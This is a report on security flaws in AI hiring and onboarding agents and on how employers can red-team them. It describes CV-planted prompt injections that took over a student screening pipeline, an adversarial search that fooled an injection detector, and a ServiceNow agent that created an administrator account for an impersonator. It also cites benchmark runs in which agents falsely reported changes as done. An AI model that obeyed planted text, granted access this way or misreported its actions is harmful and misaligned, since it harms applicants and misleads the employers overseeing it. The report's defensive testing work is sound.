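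The Decoder's *Codewall's AI agent hacked an AI recruiter, then impersonated Trump* notes that every detail of the test comes from CodeWall and that nobody has published an independent check. Neither The Decoder nor CIO.com quotes Jack & Jill. CodeWall says it reported the flaws to the chief executive on 5 March and that the company fixed them within an hour, but in the podcast Price said the company replied within the hour and fixed them an hour or two later. He also said Jack & Jill read a draft of CodeWall's article and asked for only a few changes. That would amount to the company's agreement, but Price is the only source for it.

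CodeWall's accounts also differ on how much the agent accessed. In the podcast, Price said CodeWall could see other organisations' recruitment data. In the written report, CodeWall demonstrates access only to its own company account and infers that the method would have worked on any other. That inference is plausible because the test mode did not require control of an email address.

The takeover reportedly took under an hour, but that figure may cover only part of the work, since CodeWall's timeline starts on 28 February and lists the takeover as confirmed on 5 March. The voice tests appear under 1 March, before that confirmation. These tests did not depend on the break-in, because the voice service required no login.

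CodeWall's previous disclosure gives some reason to believe the flaws existed. Days earlier, CodeWall had reported breaking into an AI platform at the consulting firm McKinsey. According to The Decoder, McKinsey confirmed a vulnerability but said an investigation had found no unauthorised access to client data.

### The flaw in McDonald's hiring chatbot

About 90% of McDonald's franchisees recruit through McHire, a Paradox.ai platform built around a chatbot called Olivia. In 2025, security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry examined McHire for a few hours after seeing complaints that Olivia gave nonsensical answers. Their account, *Would you like an IDOR with that?*, published on ian.sh, does not mention permission from McDonald's or Paradox.ai.

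Carroll and Curry first applied for a job and tried a prompt injection on Olivia. It failed, apparently because the bot could only choose from preset replies. They then found a login page for Paradox staff and got in by guessing a default username and password, which made them administrators of a test restaurant. The system also did not check whether an account was allowed to see the record it requested, so they could read other applicants' names, contact details, application status and a token for logging in as the applicant.

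News reports described the flaw as exposing 64 million applicants. That figure seems to come from the numbering of the records, since the researchers' own test application had a number just above 64 million. In *Responsible Security Update* (2025), Paradox states that the records were chats and that most contained no personal information. If so, fewer than 32 million records contained any, and some people may have had more than one record. The researchers retrieved seven records, which is too few to test Paradox's claim. Five of the seven contained personal data.

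Carroll and Curry reported the flaws to both companies on the afternoon of 30 June 2025. The password stopped working within two hours, and Paradox confirmed the next evening that it had fixed both problems. Paradox accepted full responsibility and said that nobody had logged in to the test account since 2019 and that its own security tests had missed the second flaw. It also said that, according to its records, only the researchers had accessed the account, and it promised to start paying people who report flaws.

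McDonald's said it was disappointed in Paradox and had ordered an immediate fix, according to *You Deserve Some Cybersecurity Today* in Communications of the ACM. Adam Pilton, a security adviser quoted in the article, says default passwords often remain in use because the customer and the supplier each assume the other will change them. The test account was also outside McDonald's own login system, so the company's protections did not apply.

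Paradox said the incident affected only one client. But Krebs on Security (2025) found that malware had stolen passwords from a Paradox developer's personal device that June, including logins once used for the accounts of other large employers such as Lockheed Martin and Pepsi. Paradox replied that few of the passwords still worked and that it had required a stronger login process since 2020. Krebs on Security did not report that anyone had used the passwords to read applicants' data, but the theft shows how a weakness at one supplier can threaten applicants to many employers.

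### A student hiring pipeline that obeyed its applicants

*Narrative Privilege Escalation* describes an attack on a mock hiring system from a course in applied cybersecurity. No employer used the system. It read emailed applications, sorted the contents of each CV into fields, checked the applicant against web search results, compared the CV with job offers, and wrote and sent a reply. Language models did most of this work, and each step passed its output to the next.

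The attackers took control of the extraction step with text planted in a CV. The extracted record contained further commands for the later steps, so a single CV gave the applicant a perfect match score and changed the outgoing email. In another version, the email included the employer's internal job offer, with discriminatory criteria that applicants were not supposed to see.

The web check failed for a different reason. It looked for evidence that the named person existed, so an applicant who claimed to be a celebrity passed easily. Background checks on stolen identities fail for the same reason.

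In response, the developers added a trained detector for injections, put markers around the CV text and limited the models to fixed output fields. The attackers then got the job offer again by asking for it in the body of the email, which the detector did not yet screen. When the developers extended the detector to the email, the attackers used a program to search for extra text that made the detector classify the request as harmless.

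That last attack required the detector's internal parameters, which an ordinary applicant would have only if the employer used a publicly available detector. Both bypasses also went through the email, so they don't show whether the new protections around the CV worked. A few demonstrations on one small system can't establish the attackers' conclusion that securing a language model may be theoretically impossible. A simpler fix for the leak would have been to keep the internal job offer away from the model that writes to applicants.

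### Why the commercial and student cases differ

| Case | Reached through access-control faults | Reached through the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Jack & Jill | Administrator rights over CodeWall's own company account | No confidential data |
| McDonald's and Paradox | Other applicants' chat records | Nothing |
| Student pipeline | Not tested | Match score, outgoing email, internal job offer |

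The difference probably has more to do with what each model was allowed to do than with how well it resisted manipulation. Olivia could only give preset replies, and Jack sent a request for data to human staff. The student system let its models set the score and send email without anyone checking. A company that gave Olivia similar powers could face the same attacks.

A successful prompt injection usually changes the outcome of one application, whereas an ordinary fault such as a missing access check can expose every applicant's data at once. The attackers may also differ, since a data thief has little use for a high match score. An applicant with administrator access might be able to change her own result, but neither CodeWall nor Carroll and Curry describe testing this.

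Two cases are too few to show which kind of weakness is more common. Researchers tend to publish successful break-ins, and they may stop testing a chatbot once they find an easier route. Other leaks may involve no attack. *133 Job Postings, 102 Candidates, and One Big AI Blind Spot* (O’Malior, 2026) reports that a recruiting firm exposed candidates' names and internal notes on the open web. O’Malior blames AI for the exposure, but that is her interpretation.

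No one appears to have published a test of whether hidden text changes an applicant's score on a commercial recruiting platform. For *Humanless Resources?*, Privacy International submitted identical CVs from invented candidates to identical job listings on Manatal and Talenteria in early 2026. Each platform gave the same CV different scores, and on Talenteria the differences were large enough to decide between an interview and a rejection. A test of hidden text would therefore need many repetitions to distinguish the text's effect from this variation.

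Both platforms also preferred a CV that ChatGPT wrote, based on the job description, over one written by a human, even though the ChatGPT CV named no employers or universities. Privacy International was testing reliability, not security, but this preference would help a fabricated applicant, who has no real employers to name.

### Why mistakes in onboarding cost more

Some onboarding agents only answer questions or track tasks. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists one agent that guides new hires and another that assigns and follows up on tasks across HR, IT, facilities and managers. An agent that completes such tasks itself may need permission to read identity documents, enter bank details, create accounts and order equipment.

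When a résumé screener recommends an unsuitable candidate, later steps of hiring can still catch the mistake. If an interview, a manager's review and a background check each stopped half of the unsuitable candidates, one wrong recommendation in eight would end in a hire. An onboarding agent acts after those steps, and the account it creates works immediately. The employer can close the account later but can't recover data that someone has already copied. A new account may also give access to widely shared personal files like those Material Security found, so the harm can extend beyond one vacancy.

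There appears to be no published security test from 2025 or 2026 of a dedicated onboarding agent that can open accounts, and no public report of anyone deceiving one. The closest evidence comes from a general workplace platform and from simulated office tasks.

### An AI agent that created an administrator account

Employees use ServiceNow to order equipment and get technical support, among other things. In October 2025, the security company AppOmni found that some of ServiceNow's connections for outside AI agents used the same secret key for every customer and identified users by email address alone. Someone with the key could therefore pose as any user whose address they knew.

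AppOmni judged that this flaw would have been relatively minor without AI. An attacker could pose as an administrator and ask support staff to set up an account for a contractor, but could not see the staff's replies. However, ServiceNow also supplied an AI agent that could create records throughout the system. AppOmni's researcher posed as an administrator and had this agent create a new user and give it full administrator rights.

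The agent asked for confirmation before each change, but it accepted that confirmation from the same attacker posing as an administrator. An approval step protects against this only if the approval comes through a channel the attacker doesn't control.

AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October, and ServiceNow fixed it a week later by changing the keys and removing the agent. AppOmni does not mention having prior permission for the research. ServiceNow, unlike Jack & Jill, has publicly confirmed the central fault. In an advisory quoted in TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation*, ServiceNow said that an outsider could impersonate a user and do whatever that user was allowed to do. It rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10.

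The public record for the vulnerability, GCVE's *CVE-2025-12420*, classifies it as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges" and lists no known exploitation. AppOmni, which sells protection for ServiceNow's AI agents, calls it the most severe AI-driven vulnerability yet.

The contrast between ordinary faults and AI is less clear in this case. Access again came through a weak identity check, and nobody had to trick the model into breaking its rules. But the agent's powers were so broad that exploiting this limited flaw gave control of the whole system.

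### How current models handle HR requests

In *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues (2026) tested 19 current models as agents in simulated companies. Each model attempted 41 tasks three times. The software recorded every change the agents attempted but blocked it from taking effect. Of the 2,304 runs that produced an answer, 40% contained a violation, such as a false claim or a disclosure of confidential data. The best four models had violation rates of 22% to 24%. These rates don't represent everyday work, because the researchers built an opportunity for a mistake into nearly every task.

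Only two tasks involved HR records. In one, the system rejected an attempt to record an employee's authorisation, and the agent had to report the failure. In the other, a user wrongly claimed that an employee had been dismissed and asked the agent to confirm it. These two tasks account for 114 of the 2,337 runs, so the overall rate is weak evidence about HR work.

In another task, closer to onboarding, a user urged the agent to give someone administrator access to the company's cloud account, although there was no record of approval. Across the benchmark, models took or attempted an action against policy in only 13 runs, and almost all of these were attempts to delete records in a different task. The models seem to have granted the unapproved access rarely, if ever.

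The models were much less reliable in reporting what had happened. In 290 runs, a model made a false claim, typically that a change had gone through when the system had refused it. A similar error by an HR agent could leave a manager wrongly believing that the agent had closed a dismissed worker's account.

Models also relied on misleading messages. In one task, chat messages wrongly said that a solved support ticket had been reopened, and the agents reported it as open in 47 of 57 runs, although the ticket system showed otherwise. An onboarding agent with this weakness might not look at the result of an identity check if a message said the check was complete.

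An older benchmark, *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025), included an onboarding assistant among its 21 simulated roles. It tested whether 20 open-weight models would refuse questions outside their assigned role. On average, the models failed to recognise 12% of plainly off-topic questions and 71% of disguised ones. The results show how easily models leave their role, but the assistants only answered questions and had no power over accounts, so the benchmark didn't test what an agent with real access would do.

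None of these tests covers the simplest way to deceive an onboarding agent, which is for a fabricated applicant to accept a job offer and then ask for the same laptop and accounts as every other new employee. An agent that follows its instructions perfectly will provide them, so the applicant doesn't need to plant text or break into anything.

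## How a hiring agent can be red-teamed

Red-teaming is authorised testing in which people or programs play the attacker to find weaknesses. An employer mainly needs to know whether manipulating an application improves its result in the employer's own hiring system. The employer can't learn this from published research, because most experiments gave planted text directly to a model, without the employer's file reader, prompt or reviewers. The employer and its software vendor can test the model and these other parts together.

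### What current guidance asks for

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security standards, gives the most detailed advice. Its *AI security testing* describes a cycle in which testers define the scope, study the system, choose and run attacks, judge the harm, and test again after developers fix the weaknesses. The guide recommends testing with the same model, prompts, tools and permissions as the live system. Because an LLM's answers vary, the guide also recommends running each attack several times and reporting how often it succeeds.

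A newer OWASP manual, listed in OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation*, divides a red-teaming exercise into eight phases. According to NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, the exercise starts with agreed rules of engagement and ends with developers turning successful attacks into repeatable tests. OWASP was still taking public comments on the manual in July 2026.

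The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has concentrated on terminology and measurement. In November 2026, it released a draft classification of attacks on AI agents and the corresponding defences, with comments due by 18 December (NIST, 2026). NIST intends the draft to inform later practice guides, so it doesn't yet give employers a procedure. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes another NIST draft, a four-stage method for organisations that want to build their own tests rather than rely on standard ones.

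Government AI institutes differ in how much guidance they give on red-teaming. Japan AISI's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) divides it into three processes and supplies sample documents for each. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of such institutes, does not cover red-teaming in its evaluation guidance. All these documents address AI systems in general, so employers have to work out the hiring cases themselves.

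### Permission and a safe copy

Testers need written permission before they start. If the employer rents its applicant tracking system, the vendor usually has to agree as well as the employer's management. The permission should name the systems and accounts in scope, the dates, the data testers may use, and a person who can stop the test. Without such an agreement, as in CodeWall's test of Jack & Jill, nobody has decided in advance what to do if the tester reaches real applicants' data.

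Testers who use an AI agent as the attacker need further precautions. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) lists ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take. They include setting technical limits beforehand, monitoring for unexpected activity, shutting the agent down, and strengthening containment before it resumes. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but an attacking agent with access to personnel records calls for similar care.

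Testing is safest on a separate copy of the system. The copy should include the text extractor, parser, filters and score thresholds as well as the model, because any of them can change the result. For example, if the extractor drops hidden text, a test of the model alone will exaggerate the danger. tairc's *Prompt Injection Testing Without Publishing a Misuse Manual* recommends writing a versioned description of the complete system before testing, so that the employer can tell whether a later change of model or prompt has made the results out of date.

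The applicants in the copy should be synthetic, with email addresses that the testers control. Any connection to outgoing mail, calendars, payroll or equipment orders should lead to a dummy account. Barach used only synthetic résumés, partly because real ones are personal data under laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation.

Synthetic résumés can make a test unrealistically easy, however. Barach's résumés averaged only 462 characters, or a few sentences, and he acknowledges they were more uniform than real ones. An employer should vary the length, layout and quality, and include many borderline candidates, whose outcomes are most likely to change with a small shift in score.

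### What the agent can read and do

OWASP asks testers to list every agent, tool, data source and outside input before they choose attacks. For a hiring system, the list might look like this:

| Part of the process | What the applicant supplies | Possible actions | Final outcome to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Résumé screener | Form answers and the whole file | Score, rank, reject | Who reaches the shortlist |
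| Interview bot | Speech, video or typed answers | Choose questions, score answers | Who advances |
| HR agent | Emails and attachments | Send messages, change records, book interviews | Messages sent and records changed |
| Identity check | Documents and live video | Pass, fail, refer to a person | Impostors passed and genuine people failed |
| Human reviewer | Whatever the earlier steps forward | Accept, reject, ask for evidence | The decision, and whether the reviewer opened the file |
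| Onboarding agent | Documents, bank details, delivery address | Create accounts, order equipment | Accounts, access rights and deliveries |

Testers should check the final outcome in the system that records it, such as the list of user accounts, rather than rely on the agent's report, which was sometimes false in Sadon and colleagues' tests.

Testers can check some controls without involving the LLM. OWASP recommends sending requests directly to the software that grants access, because a rule that exists only in the model's prompt may fail if an injection succeeds. In the test copy, a tester could use the onboarding agent's account to request administrator rights for a new hire, which the access software should refuse.

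### Choosing the test cases

OWASP advises testers to start with a public collection of attacks and adapt it to the system's purpose. Barach's benchmark is open source, though an employer would have to extend it to PDF and word-processor files. Baxi and colleagues have published the code for their ranking experiments. For HR agents, the closest public benchmark may be AgentDojo, from ETH Zurich, which simulates office, travel, messaging and banking tasks, but an employer would have to add hiring tasks.

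The test cases should also reflect what real applicants do. Most hidden text in real résumés contains no command, so a test set of only commands would miss the most common kind. A useful set also includes openly false claims, fabricated applicants and many honest applications.

Testers should submit each test file through the normal upload page. For tests that use documents, OWASP advises confirming that the planted text reaches the model before checking whether the model acts on it. If the text never arrives, testers have learned that the extractor works but nothing about the model.

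### Measuring the effect of a manipulation

The basic test compares each manipulated application with an identical one without the manipulation. Barach's benchmark does this, counting an attack as successful only if it changes the screening outcome. Testers should record both the score and the decision. A rise from 62 to 70 gets the applicant an interview if the threshold is 65, but not if it is 75.

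Some clean applications will also get a better result on a second run, so testers have to measure how often this happens. Suppose a screener labels 200 clean résumés twice, and the second label is higher for 12 of them (6%). With planted text, the label is higher for 30 (15%). A tester who skipped the repeat run would report 15% as the text's effect. Subtracting the 6% gives an effect of about 9 percentage points, though with samples of this size it could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 15.

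Testers should run the manipulated and clean versions the same number of times, because comparing the best of five manipulated runs with a single clean one would make even a useless attack look effective. They should also keep failed runs. Baxi and colleagues discarded any output that did not rank all ten candidates, which is reasonable in an experiment on rankings. In a working system, however, an application that produces an invalid output may disappear or receive a default score, so the employer needs to know how often this happens.

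### Several manipulators and many honest applicants

Baxi and colleagues varied the number of injectors because testing one manipulated application at a time can't show what happens when several compete for the same job. A pool of ten applicants has 252 possible groups of five injectors and 1,023 possible groups of any size, so testing every group for 30 rounds would take 30,690 rankings for each model and text. To avoid running that many, an employer can test a random sample of groups. It should also count how many qualified honest candidates lose a place on the shortlist, since successful manipulation harms them.

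An overactive defence can reject honest applicants, so the employer should report false rejections alongside successful attacks. Milliman's *Securing AI agents* (2026) gives both rates for a commercial firewall protecting a fictional travel assistant. The firewall missed 6% of attacks and blocked 4% of legitimate requests, meeting Milliman's target of less than 10% for each.

The same error rates would be much less acceptable in hiring. If 10 of 1,000 applicants hide text, the firewall would block about 9 of them and about 40 honest applicants. At the 10% limit, it would block 99 honest applicants. An employer should set its limit as the number of honest applicants blocked per thousand applications, and check whether the errors affect some groups more, such as people writing in a second language.

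### What 100 failed attacks can prove

A test with no successful attacks doesn't show that the success rate is zero. As with the hand review of 100 unflagged hireEZ résumés, the true rate could still be about 3%, because at that rate 100 independent attacks would all fail about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). An applicant can apply for many jobs and needs only one success, so even a low rate may be worth exploiting.

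| True success rate | Chance that 100 trials find nothing | Chance of at least one success in 30 applications | In 100 applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5% | 60% | 95% |
| 1% | 37% | 26% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 3% | 10% |

These figures assume that the attempts are independent. Running one résumé against one job 100 times mainly measures how the agent handles that pair, so the trials should use many résumés and jobs. A statistical method called a mixed model can separate differences between test items from variation between runs. In tests on 22 leading AI models, NIST found that such methods often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

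CAISI, NIST's AI centre (now called CAISSI), reports in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, that five kinds of attack on an AI agent succeeded 57% of the time on average. After 25 attempts at each, the average rose to 80%. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance, at least one success in 25 would have been practically certain, so some cases must have resisted repeated attempts. An applicant who sends the same résumé to the same system may likewise gain less from repetition than the table suggests, while one who applies to many different employers may gain more.

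The 57% average also combined harmless actions, such as sending an innocuous email, with serious ones, such as running a malicious program. CAISI recommends examining each task separately. An employer testing a hiring system would learn very little from a single rate that covers both a raised score and an unauthorised user account.

### Why a fixed test set understates the risk

A fixed test set contains only known attacks, and developers may have trained or adjusted the system to resist them. An adaptive attacker can find new ones.

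CAISI measured the difference on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024. The strongest attack already in AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time, while the strongest one CAISI developed for this model with testers from the UK AI Security Institute succeeded 81% of the time. They developed the attacks on one set of tasks and measured them on another, so the increase can't come from fitting the attacks to the test tasks. The model is old, so the 81% is weak evidence about current models, but an employer that had tested this model with only AgentDojo's existing attacks would have greatly underestimated the risk.

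CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports on a later competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models and found at least one successful attack on each. This shows that determined attackers eventually succeed, but not that they do so easily, since each model faced about 19,000 attempts on average. The number of successful attacks varied sharply between models. Attacks that beat the more resistant models often worked on weaker ones too, but the reverse was not true. A strong model may therefore appear safer than it is if the test set is drawn from attacks on weak models.

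An employer can run a fixed set of test cases after every software change. Before launch and after major updates, it can also have skilled testers attack the system, adjusting their attacks based on how it responds. The testers should report how many attempts they made and how many hours they spent, because "no successful attack" means little without that information. They should also withhold some test cases from the developers, who could otherwise fix those cases without fixing the underlying weakness.

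The employer should report both results, because the fixed set represents an ordinary applicant, while the adaptive test represents a well-equipped attacker, such as a seller of résumé templates.

### Testing the identity check and the human reviewer

Testing each step separately can give a misleading estimate of how often manipulation gets through the whole process. Suppose planted text gets past the screener in 20% of cases, and reviewers who don't see an AI score catch half of all manipulated applications. Multiplying the two rates suggests that 10% get through. But Lakhiwal and colleagues found that reviewers tend to rely on an AI score when they see one, so the true figure could be closer to 20%. To find out, testers have to send the same synthetic applicant through every step.

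To test the human review, the employer can give some reviewers a manipulated application and others a clean version of it, mixed in with their usual work. OWASP recommends testing whether urgency, confusion or fatigue from repeated approvals leads people to approve things they would normally stop. A hiring test could therefore include a busy day with hundreds of applications. The employer should tell reviewers about these tests in advance and use the results to improve the process rather than to discipline individuals.

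The identity check should be tested with real volunteers, because its main harm is to the genuine people it rejects. They should include people with disabilities, poor internet connections, and documents from different countries. Even if the check accepts 100 out of 100 genuine volunteers, it could still wrongly reject about 3% of genuine applicants. To test for stand-ins, the employer can have a colleague attend an interview in place of another volunteer, with everyone's written consent, and see whether a later step detects the switch.

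Testers should not forge official documents, or use a real person's identity without permission. A background check on an invented person will probably fail because that person has no records, so the result doesn't show how the check handles a stolen identity. The employer can instead ask the background-check company for test records and specimen documents.

### Sending fake applications to real employers

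Researchers outside a company may want to send manipulated applications to its live system. Social scientists have long sent invented applications to employers to measure discrimination, usually without asking first. They argue that employers who knew about the test would behave differently, and that the public has a strong interest in the result.

That argument is weaker for manipulated résumés. Being watched doesn't change how a test copy of the software behaves, so researchers can often measure the same effect without deceiving an employer. A live test wastes recruiters' time, and a successful manipulation may take an interview from a real applicant, who never agreed to take part. Zhang and colleagues decided against live testing for this reason.

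The strongest argument for live testing is that vendors may refuse researchers access and employers may never publish their own results. But researchers have less harmful options. If a vendor's terms allow it, they could open a customer account and post their own vacancy. They could also ask an employer's management for permission without telling the recruiters, and withdraw each test application before it displaces a real applicant.

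Publishing the results creates a further risk, because applicants could copy a successful attack from a detailed account of it. OWASP asks testers to include the steps that reproduce each finding. The developers need those steps, but a public report can leave them out and describe only the type of attack, its success rate and the fix.

### Which laws require testing

The EU AI Act classifies software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Article 9 requires the provider, usually the vendor, to test such a system before putting it on the market, using metrics and thresholds defined in advance. Article 15 requires appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including resilience against outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change the system's output. The article mentions inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes. Planted résumé text seems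 to fit that description, although the article doesn't name prompt injection.

For hiring systems, a 2026 amendment postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Even then, the Act won't explicitly require red-teaming of a hiring system. It does require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them adversarially, but that testing doesn't cover an employer's parser, prompt or permissions. An employer that uses a vendor's system has lighter duties, such as following the instructions, assigning trained people to oversee the system and monitoring its operation. An employer that builds its own screener will generally count as the provider and have to do the testing itself.

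The main US state and local rules on hiring software address discrimination. New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent bias audit of certain automated hiring tools within the year before their use. The audit compares results by sex, race and ethnicity, so a screener that follows every command hidden in a résumé could still pass. An Illinois law in force since January 2026 prohibits employers from using AI in discriminatory ways and requires them to notify people when they use it. Colorado passed a broader law on algorithmic discrimination in 2024 but postponed it in 2025, so employers there should confirm which version and date apply.

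Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, encourages testing by giving a legal defence to companies that discover their own violations through adversarial testing or red-teaming. None of these four laws specifically requires employers to test whether applicants can manipulate their software. But a safeguard against manipulation that wrongly rejects more applicants from one ethnic group could violate discrimination law, so employers have a legal reason to measure false rejections by group.
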